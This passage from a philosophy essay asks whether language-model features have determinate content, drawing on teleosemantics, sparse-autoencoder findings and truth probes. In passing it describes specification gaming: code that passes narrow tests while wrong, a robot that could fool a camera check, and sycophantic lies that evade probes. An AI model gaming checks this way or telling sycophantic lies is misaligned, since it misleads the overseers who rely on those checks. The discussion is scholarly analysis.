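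The feature misrepresents the facts if it is supposed to track them, but it works as it should if it is supposed to track what raters believe. The training procedure gives no reason to prefer the first description. The formula for DPO contains the probabilities of the two answers and a record of which one the raters preferred, but no term for the facts about the Moon. This is hard to see in the toy case, which stipulates that the preferred answer is always accurate.

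Papineau's recipe gives the same result. It says that a state's truth condition is whatever ensures that the response to it achieves its purpose. Here the response is to give a certain answer, and the purpose is approval, the result that training preserves. If the raters believe the answer, that ensures approval, whether or not the answer is true. If there are 1,000 questions and the raters share a false belief about 50 of them, a feature that matched their beliefs would get approval every time, while one that matched the facts would get it 950 times and training would work against it on the other 50.

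A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière might say that the purpose of the tuning was accuracy, since the instructions specified it. But this reply, like the theory of deployment functions, appeals to what the developers and raters intended. It therefore makes functions depend on people, which Coelho Mollo and Millière want to avoid.

They have a better reply when the raters' mistakes are not shared. Suppose tired raters mark a random 5 percent of sums wrongly. A feature that tracked the correct total would match 95 percent of the ratings, and no feature could do better on new sums because the mistakes would be unpredictable. The feature would persist because it carried information about arithmetic. It would carry no information about the raters' mistakes, so it would be strange to say that training selected it for tracking what they believed. The belief that the wall is visible is different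 because many people have written it down, and a network can learn to predict it. The same contrast applies to the writers of the training text, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out while their shared ones do not.

In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Its training had rewarded right answers, but it had learned to respond to slight movements that people made when it reached the number they expected. Researchers could similarly test whether a feature covaries with the right answer or with what raters believe, by looking at questions on which the raters are wrong. The result would be evidence about the feature's function only if training had included enough such questions to favour tracking one over the other.

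Some ratings may not express a belief. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) urges developers to distinguish raters who have different preferences from those who have none. A rater who has no view about two answers but must choose one will still produce a rating. If training selected a feature for predicting such choices, its function might concern only the order in which the answers appeared on screen.

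### Code, proofs and robots

Automatic tests can catch mistakes that human raters share. Much current post-training rewards a model for writing programs that pass such tests. Beginners in the programming language Python often assume that the line "x = x.sort()" puts the list x in order. The command does sort the list, but it returns an empty value, which then replaces x. Raters who made the same assumption as the beginners would reward a program that contained this line. But when the program runs, x will no longer be a list where one is needed, and the program will fail the test whatever anyone believes.

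This is a much better case for functions that concern something outside text and opinion. A feature that helps the model avoid the line of code persists because of how computers execute that line. But people write the tests, so their mistakes can still affect training. If a program must identify leap years and all the tests use years between 1901 and 2099, a program that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass. It will be wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. Training would not penalise a feature that led to this program, so the feature's function would concern what happens when the program runs on those tests, not the calendar.

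Proof checkers leave less room for this kind of error. A checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so raters' approval cannot make it accept a bad argument. People can still state the wrong theorem, but the checker will then accept only a correct proof of that theorem. Yet proofs are more like games of Othello than weather reports, because their correctness depends only on the text and the checker's rules. Selecting a feature for finding valid proofs would therefore not depend on raters' beliefs, but the feature would not have to track anything that happens outside the symbols, unless mathematical facts count as part of the world.

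Connecting a network to a robot or training it on images is not enough to give its features functions that concern the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction into simple actions and a robot performs them. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so its features get no new functions from them. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear pressure on it to track anything beyond what the matching requires.

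They expect more from models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which train a single network to turn images and instructions into movements. In their 2026 post, they add Google's Gemini Robotics and say that at least some internal states in such systems persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the intended way. Whether that is true depends on how the network is trained. If it learns by copying recorded movements, the loss measures how far its movement differs from the recorded one, so a demonstrator's bad habit counts as correct. If the network instead tries to put a cup on a shelf, and training reinforces whatever gets the cup there, a feature for the cup's position persists because of where the cup is. Even then, something has to measure success. If a camera does, the arm might learn to hold the cup in front of the shelf, where it only looks as if it is in place.

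A comment by Wojciech Kryszak below the post raises the opposite worry, that these conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also adjust the internal states of a simple controller, such as a car's cruise control, until it works well. Kryszak asks what the difference is, given that people judge success in both cases. When the reward comes from the cup and the shelf, people no longer judge each attempt, but the controller could learn that way too. Coelho Mollo and Millière may have to accept that its states would then have some simple content about speed.

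Even a robot that learned from its own successes would not satisfy Cojocariu, because nothing is at stake for it in the way food is for the frog. Cojocariu also argues that a system must learn from a series of encounters, each at a particular place and time, which training on large batches of data in parallel does not provide, even if the data come from a camera. These differences between robots and animals may be important. But training that depends on where the cup is meets the demand for a standard that comes from the world. It is not clear why an agent must also care about the cup before its internal states can be wrong about it.

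### One feature and three kinds of training

Suppose developers make three copies of a pre-trained model that has a feature labelled "correct code". They train the first copy on more published code, the second on raters' judgements of programs, and the third on the results of running programs. For a while the feature remains the same direction in all three copies, and it activates on the line "x = x.sort()", which many beginners have published and the raters believe is correct.

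If functions come from training, the feature may have a different function in each copy. In the first, it is supposed to track which code people tend to write or praise, and in the second, what the raters will accept. It is right in both cases. In the third, it is supposed to track whether the code works, so it is wrong. This argument extends Williams's conclusion about the tasks of whole models to single features.

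Unlike the Swamp LLM, this case needs no coincidence, and the difference between the copies eventually shows. When a program fails because of the line, the third copy's training tends to weaken the feature's response to that line. The second copy's training has no such effect as long as the raters keep their false belief. Developers could compare checkpoints of the three copies to see when the feature stops responding to the line, which would be direct evidence of what each kind of training selects for.

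Most commercial models go through all three kinds of training, one after another or mixed together. A single feature may therefore have persisted first because it predicted what programmers write, then because it pleased raters, and later because the programs ran. If only recent selection counts, as Garson suggests, the feature's function changed during training, though its direction may have changed little. If earlier selection counts too, the feature has several functions, and on the line "x = x.sort()" it performs two of them and fails at the third.

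## Could a feature have one determinate content?

A feature that goes through several kinds of training may acquire several functions, but even a single history of selection can fail to settle what a feature's function is, because the same history fits more than one description. Philosophers usually discuss this with the example of a frog that shoots out its tongue when it sees anything small, dark and moving. Near a pond, most such things are flies, and flies are food. The visual state that triggers the tongue could mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or just that something small, dark and moving is there. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet rolling past, the state is false on the first two readings and true on the third.

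### Why selection fits several descriptions

Fodor refined the example by supposing that, where the frog lives, every fly is small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have fed the frog's ancestors equally well. In a passage that Hutto and Myin quote, he wrote that only the number of flies a frog eats matters to Darwin, not the description it eats them under. Hutto and Myin conclude that explanations by selection are extensional, meaning that they stay true when one description replaces another that picks out the same things. They think a contentful state represents its object under a particular description, so they infer that selection cannot supply content.

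Fodor's supposition is unrealistic, but the problem doesn't depend on it. Selection favours a trait for a chain of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of antelopes whose blood came to take up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, stayed healthier and had more young. Each of these effects helps explain why the trait spread, so each could count as its function. The frog's detector has a similar chain of effects, from detecting small, dark, moving things to catching prey to feeding the frog.

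The frog's state covaries with the fly, but also with earlier links in the chain, such as the light that travels from the fly to the frog's eye and the image that light forms on the retina. *The Concept of Representation in ML* describes the same difficulty for a state that dogs cause, since reflected light and a retinal image come between the dog and the state.

### Food, flies or moving specks

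Millikan argues that the receiver's needs determine the content. The mechanism that moves the tongue evolved because it fed frogs, and it fed them only when there was food where they snapped. The state therefore means roughly "frog food here now", and not that light or a retinal image is present, because neither feeds the frog. Critics object that this content threatens to become absurdly specific. A frog doesn't benefit from eating an infected fly, or a healthy one when a crow is nearby, so perhaps the state means that there is uninfected food and no crow. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of signalling these conditions only if something reaching the eye carried information about them, and nothing does.

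Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to show what else this answer implies. These colour-blind animals acquire a mutation that makes them respond to red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are no snorf around, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag in the middle. Millikan accepts this implication and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it.

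Neander's theory implies that the kimu represent red. She argues that selection can favour a visual system only for responses it can make, and no frog's eye responds to nutritional value as such. On her view, the frog's state therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and snapping at the pellet is not a mistake. Error is still possible, since frogs with certain brain injuries snap at an experimenter's hand. Manolo Martínez prefers "fly" as the content, because being a fly explains why the other properties so often occur together. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that none of the existing accounts solves the problem, and proposes another version of teleosemantics.

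Goode and Griffiths deny that anyone has to choose one description, because the descriptions complement one another. Combined, the descriptions would give the frog's state the content "small, dark and moving, nutritious, fitness enhancing, fly". Hutto and Myin allow that this might be a principled way to assign contents. They still have other objections to contents fixed by ancestry, but those would apply equally if selection picked out exactly one description.

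Others think content need not be determinate. Neander's reading may be more useful to a scientist who studies the frog's vision, and Millikan's to one who studies its diet. Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving such cases open. Bergman (2021) compares the frog's indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it probably does not extend to human beliefs. "Tall" has borderline cases but is still false of a very short man. Similarly, a frog that snaps at a fly is right on all of these readings, and one that snaps at a hand is wrong on all of them. The readings differ only on cases such as pellets. Fodor's argument therefore shows at most that the frog's state, if it has a truth condition, has a slightly indeterminate one.

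### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest of three dictionaries that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, made from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. The paper names the feature after the bridge itself, while Anthropic's summary of the work calls it "sensitive to mentions" of the bridge, which is not quite the same. These are some of the contents it could have:

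| Possible content | When a strong activation would be wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The thing described is the Golden Gate Bridge | A tourist uses that name for a different bridge |
| The input mentions or shows the bridge | The input is about a similar bridge in Lisbon |
| The tokens "Golden Gate Bridge" have just occurred | The input is a Greek article about the bridge |
| The context is one of San Francisco landmarks and similar monuments | The input is a recipe for soup |
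| "Write about the bridge" (an instruction) | Never false, but unfulfilled if the model writes about something else |

Templeton and colleagues tested the feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, it had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. This is good evidence that the feature is not about the English tokens, provided that it is usually right. But in Papineau's vervet monkey example, a signal could be false nearly every time and still keep its content. Someone could therefore insist that the feature is about English words and is wrong about every photograph. It would be strange for training to select for that,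 but the activations alone do not rule it out.

The weaker activations are harder to interpret. They occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations, and whether a weak response is an error depends on which is right. If the feature's strength corresponds to the model's confidence that the bridge is present, a weak response to another landmark is a low-confidence error. If the feature covers a family of places with the bridge at its centre, the same response is correct. The response might also be interference from features whose directions are not quite perpendicular. Or the dictionary may have failed to separate two features, or the label may be slightly off,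 and then only the researchers have made a mistake.

When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This suggests that the feature pushes the model towards certain outputs, but the feature never reaches that value by itself, so the result is limited evidence about what it ordinarily does. The feature might also be both a description and an instruction, as Millikan thinks many simple signals are. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations. One could try to separate the two roles by giving the model a passage about the bridge and asking it to change the subject. If the feature stayed active while the model wrote about something else, it would look more like a description.

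No experiment on the model could determine whether the feature represents the bridge or mentions of it. Suppose the tourist in the table crosses San Francisco's Bay Bridge by mistake and writes, "We crossed the Golden Gate Bridge at noon." The feature will be as active as if the tourist had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge, because the input is the same. Whether this activation is an error depends on whether the feature's function concerns the world or only text. An experiment also couldn't determine whether the feature's content is "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "the suspension bridge across the Golden Gate", since any passage about one is about the other.

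Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the content of another feature more thoroughly. It was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program and on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. It was also active on division by zero, so it was not limited to spelling. When the researchers strengthened it on a correct program, the model wrote an error message. When they made it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault.

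The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. But most of the errors they list would stop a program or make it report a failure, so the feature might instead mean that an error message is about to appear. Testing the feature on a program that runs without an error message but gives the wrong answer would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

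### Which pattern carries the content?

These tests assume the vehicle has already been identified, but the dictionary that identifies it is not part of the network. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for tiny input changes that would alter which concepts the dictionary reported. In most of their scenarios, they could do this without notably changing the language model's own activations. The natural conclusion in such cases is that the dictionary has gone wrong. An adversarial input can therefore make a feature look mistaken even though the network's activations have barely changed.

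Dictionaries of different sizes also yield different features. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in a dictionary of about a million, two in a dictionary of four million, and eleven more specific ones in a dictionary of 34 million. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller dictionaries had missed. They also trained second-level autoencoders that broke features into parts, many of them interpretable. They conclude that researchers should either find another way to look for basic units or choose a dictionary size that suits their task. The second option is sensible for research, but a network's own contents should not depend on a researcher's goals.

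A large dictionary can also leave a feature inactive on text that fits its label. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to its activations for text about San Francisco and (0, 1) for text about the bridge, and that all text about the bridge is also about the city. A passage about the bridge then produces (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions reconstructs it using one unit of each, for a total activity of 2. If the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) replaces the second direction, the dictionary needs only about 1.41 units of the diagonal and none of the first direction. It reconstructs everything as well as before with a smaller penalty for activity, but the San Francisco feature is now inactive on text about the bridge.

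In the second dictionary, the "San Francisco" feature is inactive on every passage about the bridge, which researchers call absorption. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which presents a general version of this result by Chanin and colleagues, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Judged by its label, the feature's inactivity is an error. But the network's activation still contains the whole of (1, 0), so the network has not lost the information about the city.

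*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual ways of matching features between dictionaries can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two features can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. Perpendicular directions can also have the same effect on the output if later layers respond to both in the same way.

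Whether there is one San Francisco feature or eleven therefore depends on what one compares. A teleosemanticist would presumably count features by what training selected. Claude 3 Sonnet's training ended before anyone made the dictionaries, so it cannot have selected the eleven features as dictionary entries. It could have selected eleven distinct patterns only if later layers used them differently, which researchers could test by intervening on each. If later layers use some of them in the same way, these are probably fragments of a single vehicle, and it would be a mistake to look for a separate content for each.

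### Haugeland's birds and a network's shortcut

Mann and Pain discuss John Haugeland's example of an imaginary species of insect-eating birds that live among butterflies, some of them poisonous. Most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow, and the birds have evolved a mechanism that detects yellow and stops them from attacking. Because of a limitation in its design, an unusual pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the mechanism, so every bird of the species avoids butterflies with that pattern, although they are generally safe to eat.

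Haugeland denies that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow. A single bird can be defective by the standards of its species, but in his view biology provides no standard by which the whole species could be wrong. Only the way the mechanism normally works could determine what it is supposed to detect, and it normally responds to the stripes. He thinks people can be wrong about a butterfly's colour because they expect it to be consistent and can check it in other ways, such as using a colorimeter or analysing the wing chemically.

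Mann and Pain think a teleosemanticist could reject Haugeland's demand that a whole species be capable of error. Millikan's theory also seems to meet that demand. Avoiding a butterfly helps a bird only if the butterfly is poisonous, so the state that stops the attack means something like "poisonous". The striped butterflies are not poisonous, so the state misrepresents them no matter how many generations of birds avoid them. On this reading the birds are wrong about poison rather than colour, so Haugeland may still be right that they do not mistake the stripes for yellow.

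Fodor had to imagine a pond where all and only the flies are small, dark and moving, but a neural network's training data can actually contain such a perfect correlation. Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 photographs to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and the photographer happened to lay every poisonous mushroom on a blue cloth and every edible one on a white cloth. A feature that responds to blue cloth predicts the right answer for every photograph, so training puts little pressure on the network to develop one that responds to the mushrooms. If someone later photographs an edible mushroom on a blue cloth, the feature becomes active and the network outputs "poisonous". The output is wrong, but it is less clear whether the feature misrepresents the photograph.

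On Neander's theory, the feature is not wrong when it responds to a photograph of a harmless mushroom with blue cloth. The feature responds to blue cloth and not to poison, so training can only have selected it for responding to blue cloth, which is present in the photograph. Millikan would ask what explains the past successes of the layers that use the feature. Those layers succeeded when their output matched the label, and the people who labelled the photographs looked at the mushrooms and ignored the cloth. This suggests that the feature is supposed to correspond to poison and is wrong in this case. The two theories therefore disagree about every photograph on which the shortcut fails, whereas for the frog they disagreed only about odd cases such as pellets.

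The birds' history contains some evidence that is missing from the network's. Their ancestors missed meals by avoiding striped butterflies, and the mechanism would not have spread if it had detected only the stripes. The network's training data included no edible mushrooms on a blue cloth, so responding to the cloth never raised the loss.

One could also say that the feature correctly represents blue cloth and that the error lies in the later layers, which treat blue cloth as a sign of poison. This fits mainstream theories of vision, in which the brain represents an object's surface features before its deeper properties. There would be a reason beyond convenience to place the error in the later layers if the network also used the feature for something else, such as naming the colour of the background. If the feature's only effect is to make the output "poisonous" more probable, its use gives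 no reason to prefer "blue cloth" to "poisonous" as its content.

### Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens

Hutto and Myin's demand that content involve a particular description also applies when two descriptions pick out the same object. Mann and Pain imagine a man called Fred who reads that Mark Twain has died and is mildly interested. Later he hears that Sam Clemens, a well-loved neighbour, has died, and he is upset. He does not know that they were the same man. His two beliefs are true in the same circumstances, yet only one upsets him. Followers of Gottlob Frege, who raised puzzles of this kind, conclude that content includes a mode of presentation, or way of picking out the object, as well as a truth condition. Such content has intensionality, which Hutto and Myin think teleosemantics cannot explain.

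Mann and Pain answer that Fred's beliefs have different vehicles but the same content. They draw on Millikan's idea of a unicept, a mental structure whose function is to represent one thing and recognise it in different circumstances. Fred has two unicepts for one man. The name "Clemens" or the sight of his neighbour activates one, and the name "Twain" or a mention of *Huckleberry Finn* activates the other. Only the first is involved in his other beliefs about his neighbour, so only the grocer's news upsets him. Mann and Pain can therefore explain his reactions by the two vehicles and their connections to his other states, without a second kind of content.

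This answer works for Twain but not for the frog. "Twain" and "Clemens" name the same man, so Fred's two beliefs are either both true or both false. "Food" and "something small, dark and moving" apply to different things, so a theorist who does without modes of presentation still has to choose between them. Mann and Pain follow Millikan and count the signal as false when the frog snaps at a shadow. Hutto and Myin's argument treats these two problems as one, but a teleosemanticist who refuses to explain intensionality must still say which things would make a signal false.

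The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a single vehicle that responds to many names for one thing. Suppose researchers instead found one feature for "Mark Twain" and another for "Samuel Clemens". On Mann and Pain's account, this would not show that the model's content has intensionality, because the two features could be two vehicles for one man. But if a prompt stated that Clemens had once piloted a steamboat and the model could not then answer a question about Twain's early career, the likely reason would be that the two features were not connected.

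The features could also be two fragments from a large dictionary, like the eleven for San Francisco. Or they could have different contents, one about texts that use the name "Twain" and the other about texts that use "Clemens". To test whether they are fragments, researchers could strengthen each in turn and compare the effects. They could not rely on Suvorikova and colleagues' measure of causal similarity, because it compares the effects of removing each feature from the same input. If no passage activated both features, their score would be zero, even if both made the same words more probable.

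### Contents without a human word

The candidates so far have all been phrases that people already use. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post about *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model's contents may be "partly or fully alien", because the pressures that shaped its internal states differ so much from those that shaped human concepts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* allows that some features may carry information that is useful to the network but hard for people to interpret.

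One of Templeton and colleagues' features may be a mild example. They labelled it "transit infrastructure", and it is strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. No common English word covers all of these, though "ways of getting through or across" comes fairly close. Other features might take a paragraph to describe, or might group things for reasons nobody would think of.

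A content of this kind could still be determinate. People don't have much use for the category "frog food", but what belongs to it is clear enough. If training selected the transit feature for responding to ways through or across something, then its response to the instructions is correct, and a researcher who scored it against the label "transit infrastructure" would wrongly record an error.

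## Does explaining a network require content at all?

Even if a theory gave every feature one determinate content, Hutto and Myin would object that the contents explain nothing. In a 2017 blog post, they wrote that we might be able to assign contents to an animal's states on evolutionary grounds without those contents being "explanatorily necessary or warranted". They think covariation, structural correspondence and a history of selection already account for what the animal does.

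The hard problem of content is to explain what could give a state truth conditions. This redundancy argument starts from the assumption, made for the sake of argument, that something could. The challenge is then to name an explanation that would fail without truth conditions.

### The song in the bird's brain

Eric Thomson's example of a young songbird, which hears an adult's song months before it sings, seems to meet the challenge. He argued that the bird must store a representation of the song, and Erik Myin answered that changed wiring is enough. When another commenter asked where in the brain the songbook was, Thomson replied that neurons in a region called HVC come to respond to recordings of the adult's song before the bird can sing it, and that blocking changes in the connections between neurons during the critical period disrupts learning. Myin did not deny this, but wrote that "nothing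 of explanatory value is added" by describing the new connections as stored information.

Thomson replied that systematic covariation *is* information, so Myin was relying on information while denying it a role. Thomson agreed that covariation alone is not representation, since otherwise a tree's shadow would represent the time. But if an internal state also has the function of covarying with something and guides behaviour, Thomson would call it a representation in the same sense that a map of New York is one.

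In a follow-up post, Hutto and Myin say that brains are sensitive to information but do not process it. They cite the philosopher Christopher Timpson's warning against picturing the transmission of information as moving potatoes or butter. Thomson objected that physiologists measure information all the time. Both points are sound, because we can measure how closely two things covary without assuming that anything passes between them.

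The comparison is the part of this case that is hardest for Myin, because something in the bird's brain has to respond to the difference between the two songs. Nobody can yet trace every step of that comparison in a bird, but researchers have traced a similar one in a small neural network.

### One mechanism, two descriptions

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked how a network could come to separate true statements from false ones. They trained tiny transformers on sequences like "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In most sequences both cities are the right capitals, and in the rest both are random. A wrong first city therefore signals that the second will be random too. Ordinary text shows a weaker version of this pattern. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked both events in a pair from the same article as certainly false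 about twice as often as chance would predict.

In the simplest version of the network, each country and each city has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Let every learned strength be 1. When the network reaches "Japan", the earlier word "France" contributes Paris − France, and "Paris" contributes France − Paris, so the two cancel. If the sequence begins "France Rome" instead, "Rome" contributes Italy − Rome, and this remains:

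Paris − France + Italy − Rome

Four perpendicular terms of length 1 make a vector of length √4 = 2. The network then normalises its whole activation vector, dividing it by its length. Suppose the rest of the vector also has length 2 and includes one unit in favour of "Tokyo". After "France Paris", the whole vector has length 2, so normalisation leaves 1/2 = 0.5 for "Tokyo". After "France Rome", the whole vector has length √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83, which leaves about 0.35 for "Tokyo" and, because of the leftover term, 0.35 for "Paris". The network therefore gives "Tokyo" a high probability after "France Paris" and spreads its predictions more evenly after "France Rome".

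The description above uses directions, weights and output probabilities. One can also describe the same mechanism by what its states are about. In those terms, the network has learned that the capital of France is Paris, represents the claim that the capital is Rome as false, and so becomes less confident that the next claim will be true.

The mechanism compares a stored item with a present one, as Thomson says the bird does. It supports Thomson to the extent that the stored item is easy to find in the weights that link France to Paris. But it also supports Myin, because the first description accounts for every output and mentions only vectors that cancel or fail to cancel. The step that uses the result responds only to the vector's length, which is the same whether the wrong city is Rome or Berlin. Hutto and Myin cite a similar point from Rosa Cao, who thinks if a single neuron receives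 a message at all, the message is something like "I'm active!"

Faithfulness is one measure of a good explanation, but we cannot use it to choose between the two descriptions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it specifies at each layer match the network's. Both descriptions fit the same activations, so they are equally faithful.

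One clear advantage of the second description is that it covers more than one mechanism. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave their networks additional layers, in some runs the networks marked the falsehood at the first city and copied the result forward, while in others they compared country and city only at the later word. The algebra differs, but in both cases a false first claim makes the network less confident about the second. Someone who had only the algebra might miss this similarity.

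But we can describe what the two networks have in common without mentioning truth. Both register whether the city matches the one that usually follows that country. This description is also more accurate, because Ravfogel and colleagues identify truth in their setting with the attribute that is frequent in training. If most sequences paired Australia with Sydney, the same mechanism would respond to "Australia Canberra" as it does to "France Rome". So the main rival to a description in terms of content is a short statement of what a feature covaries with and what it does, rather than an enormous list of weights that nobody could use.

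### What the label "true" predicts

Large language models are a harder test, because nobody can work out their outputs by hand. Researchers have trained many linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, and they often say the resulting direction represents truth. They usually score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

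If a direction represents truth, a probe trained on one kind of statement should work on others, and sometimes it does. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 25, it separated true from false statements about the locations of cities with an average score of 0.96. Sums and cities have little in common on the surface, so few labels other than "true" or "correct" would have led anyone to expect this.

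Other results don't fit the label well. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored close to 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The direction in these early layers depends on whether the sentence contains "not", and the same kind of probe handles both kinds of sentence only in the middle layers. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction became nearly perpendicular to the one they found without the question.

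A probe can fail on new statements because the network handles them differently or because the probe learned the wrong direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, separated these possibilities by training as well as testing their probes on altered statements. Typos and unusual word order made true and false statements harder to separate, roughly in proportion to how improbable the altered text was for the model. Translation into French or Spanish made them even harder to separate than the text's improbability would predict. Negation barely affected one of the more flexible probes, which suggests that earlier failures with "not" came from the probes rather than the networks.

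How much of this requires content? Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that geometry can predict transfer between probes almost perfectly. For two probe directions a and b, they computed

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test statements. This is the correlation between the two probes' readings on those statements. It accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one kind of statement worked on another, while the ordinary angle between the directions accounted for 56 percent.

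The formula doesn't mention truth, but applying it requires a second probe trained on the new kind of statement, and someone must first sort those statements into true and false. The researchers knew what to sort by because of the label. The label is useful in this way, but so is any hypothesis about covariation. A botanist who suspects that the width of tree rings covaries with rainfall knows to compare wet years with dry ones, and need not think that the rings represent rainfall.

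### Which exceptions are failures?

A description in terms of content should handle errors better, since it implies that some exceptions are mistakes. Ying and colleagues tested their probes on statements that followed the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They counted true statements as lies here, because these went against what the user asked for. A probe that followed literal truth should therefore score near 0, and one that followed honesty in their sense should score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so neither literal truth nor honesty describes what they followed.

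They scored about as badly on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specialised ones. But that probe's training data included true statements marked as lies, so "truth" is not quite the right label for what it detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the possibility that truth probes track coherence or likelihood. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every language model has a consistent truth direction.

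If we nevertheless decided that the content of some direction is "true", the cases where it fails to track truth would be errors, and we might expect training for accuracy to reduce them. We would expect this because we think training keeps the direction for tracking truth. That is a claim about the direction's function, and Hutto and Myin already accept functions. They would say that in these cases the direction fails to do what training kept it for. Calling the failure a false representation leads to no new prediction, unless having a truth condition just is having such a function, as Millikan believes.

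The evidence about training also shows that inferring a function from a label is risky. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model before post-training and 0.62 afterwards, so post-training had made the lies harder to detect with these probes.

### Steering with a truth direction

Given the label "true", we would also expect an intervention to make correct answers more probable. Ravfogel and colleagues found roughly this in Llama 3 8B. The correct answer to a factual question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to raise its probability again.

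Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several directions and measured the odds of the correct answer against a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds by about 5 percent on average, but a general direction, which separated true from false across domains, lowered them by about 7 percent. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, or that the later layers respond only to the specific directions.

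A researcher who relied only on the label would have expected the general direction to steer best. To predict the actual result, they would have needed to know which directions the later layers respond to, which is a causal fact. But the label still served as a hypothesis that could turn out wrong, and it made the result surprising and worth explaining.

Coelho Mollo and Millière list four requirements for a theory of content for networks: it should separate content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify the vehicles, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them. Hutto and Myin can reply that a causal description already meets the last two. The first two are requirements only if networks have content, so they will not persuade a sceptic. The list is a good standard for judging theories of content, but it does not show that explaining a network requires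 one.

### Must an adaptive system contain representations?

The neuroscientist Poldrack (2020) argues in *The physics of representation* that representations are unavoidable. A single grey pixel with 256 shades allows 256 images, two pixels allow 65,536, and a photograph of 1.5 million pixels allows more than anyone could list, so no system could learn the right response to each image separately. To recognise a cat in a new photograph, a system needs internal states that reflect how the world is organised, for instance that a cat remains a cat when the picture shifts by three pixels.

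One experiment with the small network of Ravfogel and colleagues used 512 subjects and 512 attributes, which makes 262,144 possible pairs. The network began to separate true from false after about a million examples, of which 1 percent were false. It had therefore seen at most about 20,000 random pairs, less than a tenth of the total. It could not have memorised most of the mismatches, but it could store 512 correct pairs and compare each new pair with them.

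The argument is convincing about representation in Poldrack's sense, which is a pattern of activity that corresponds systematically to the structure of the world and plays a causal role in behaviour. But Hutto and Myin accept that there are such patterns. They deny only that the patterns are true or false.

Poldrack discusses the case of a network that classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after an invisible change to the image. Poldrack treats this as an error, rather than taking the network's state to mean "gibbon, or altered picture of a panda", because we know the network was trained to classify objects correctly. This approach works well for the final output but helps less with a truth direction inside a language model, since the pre-training objective is to predict the next token and does not involve truth. Poldrack leaves open whether the approach extends to more abstract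 concepts.

### Habits or concepts?

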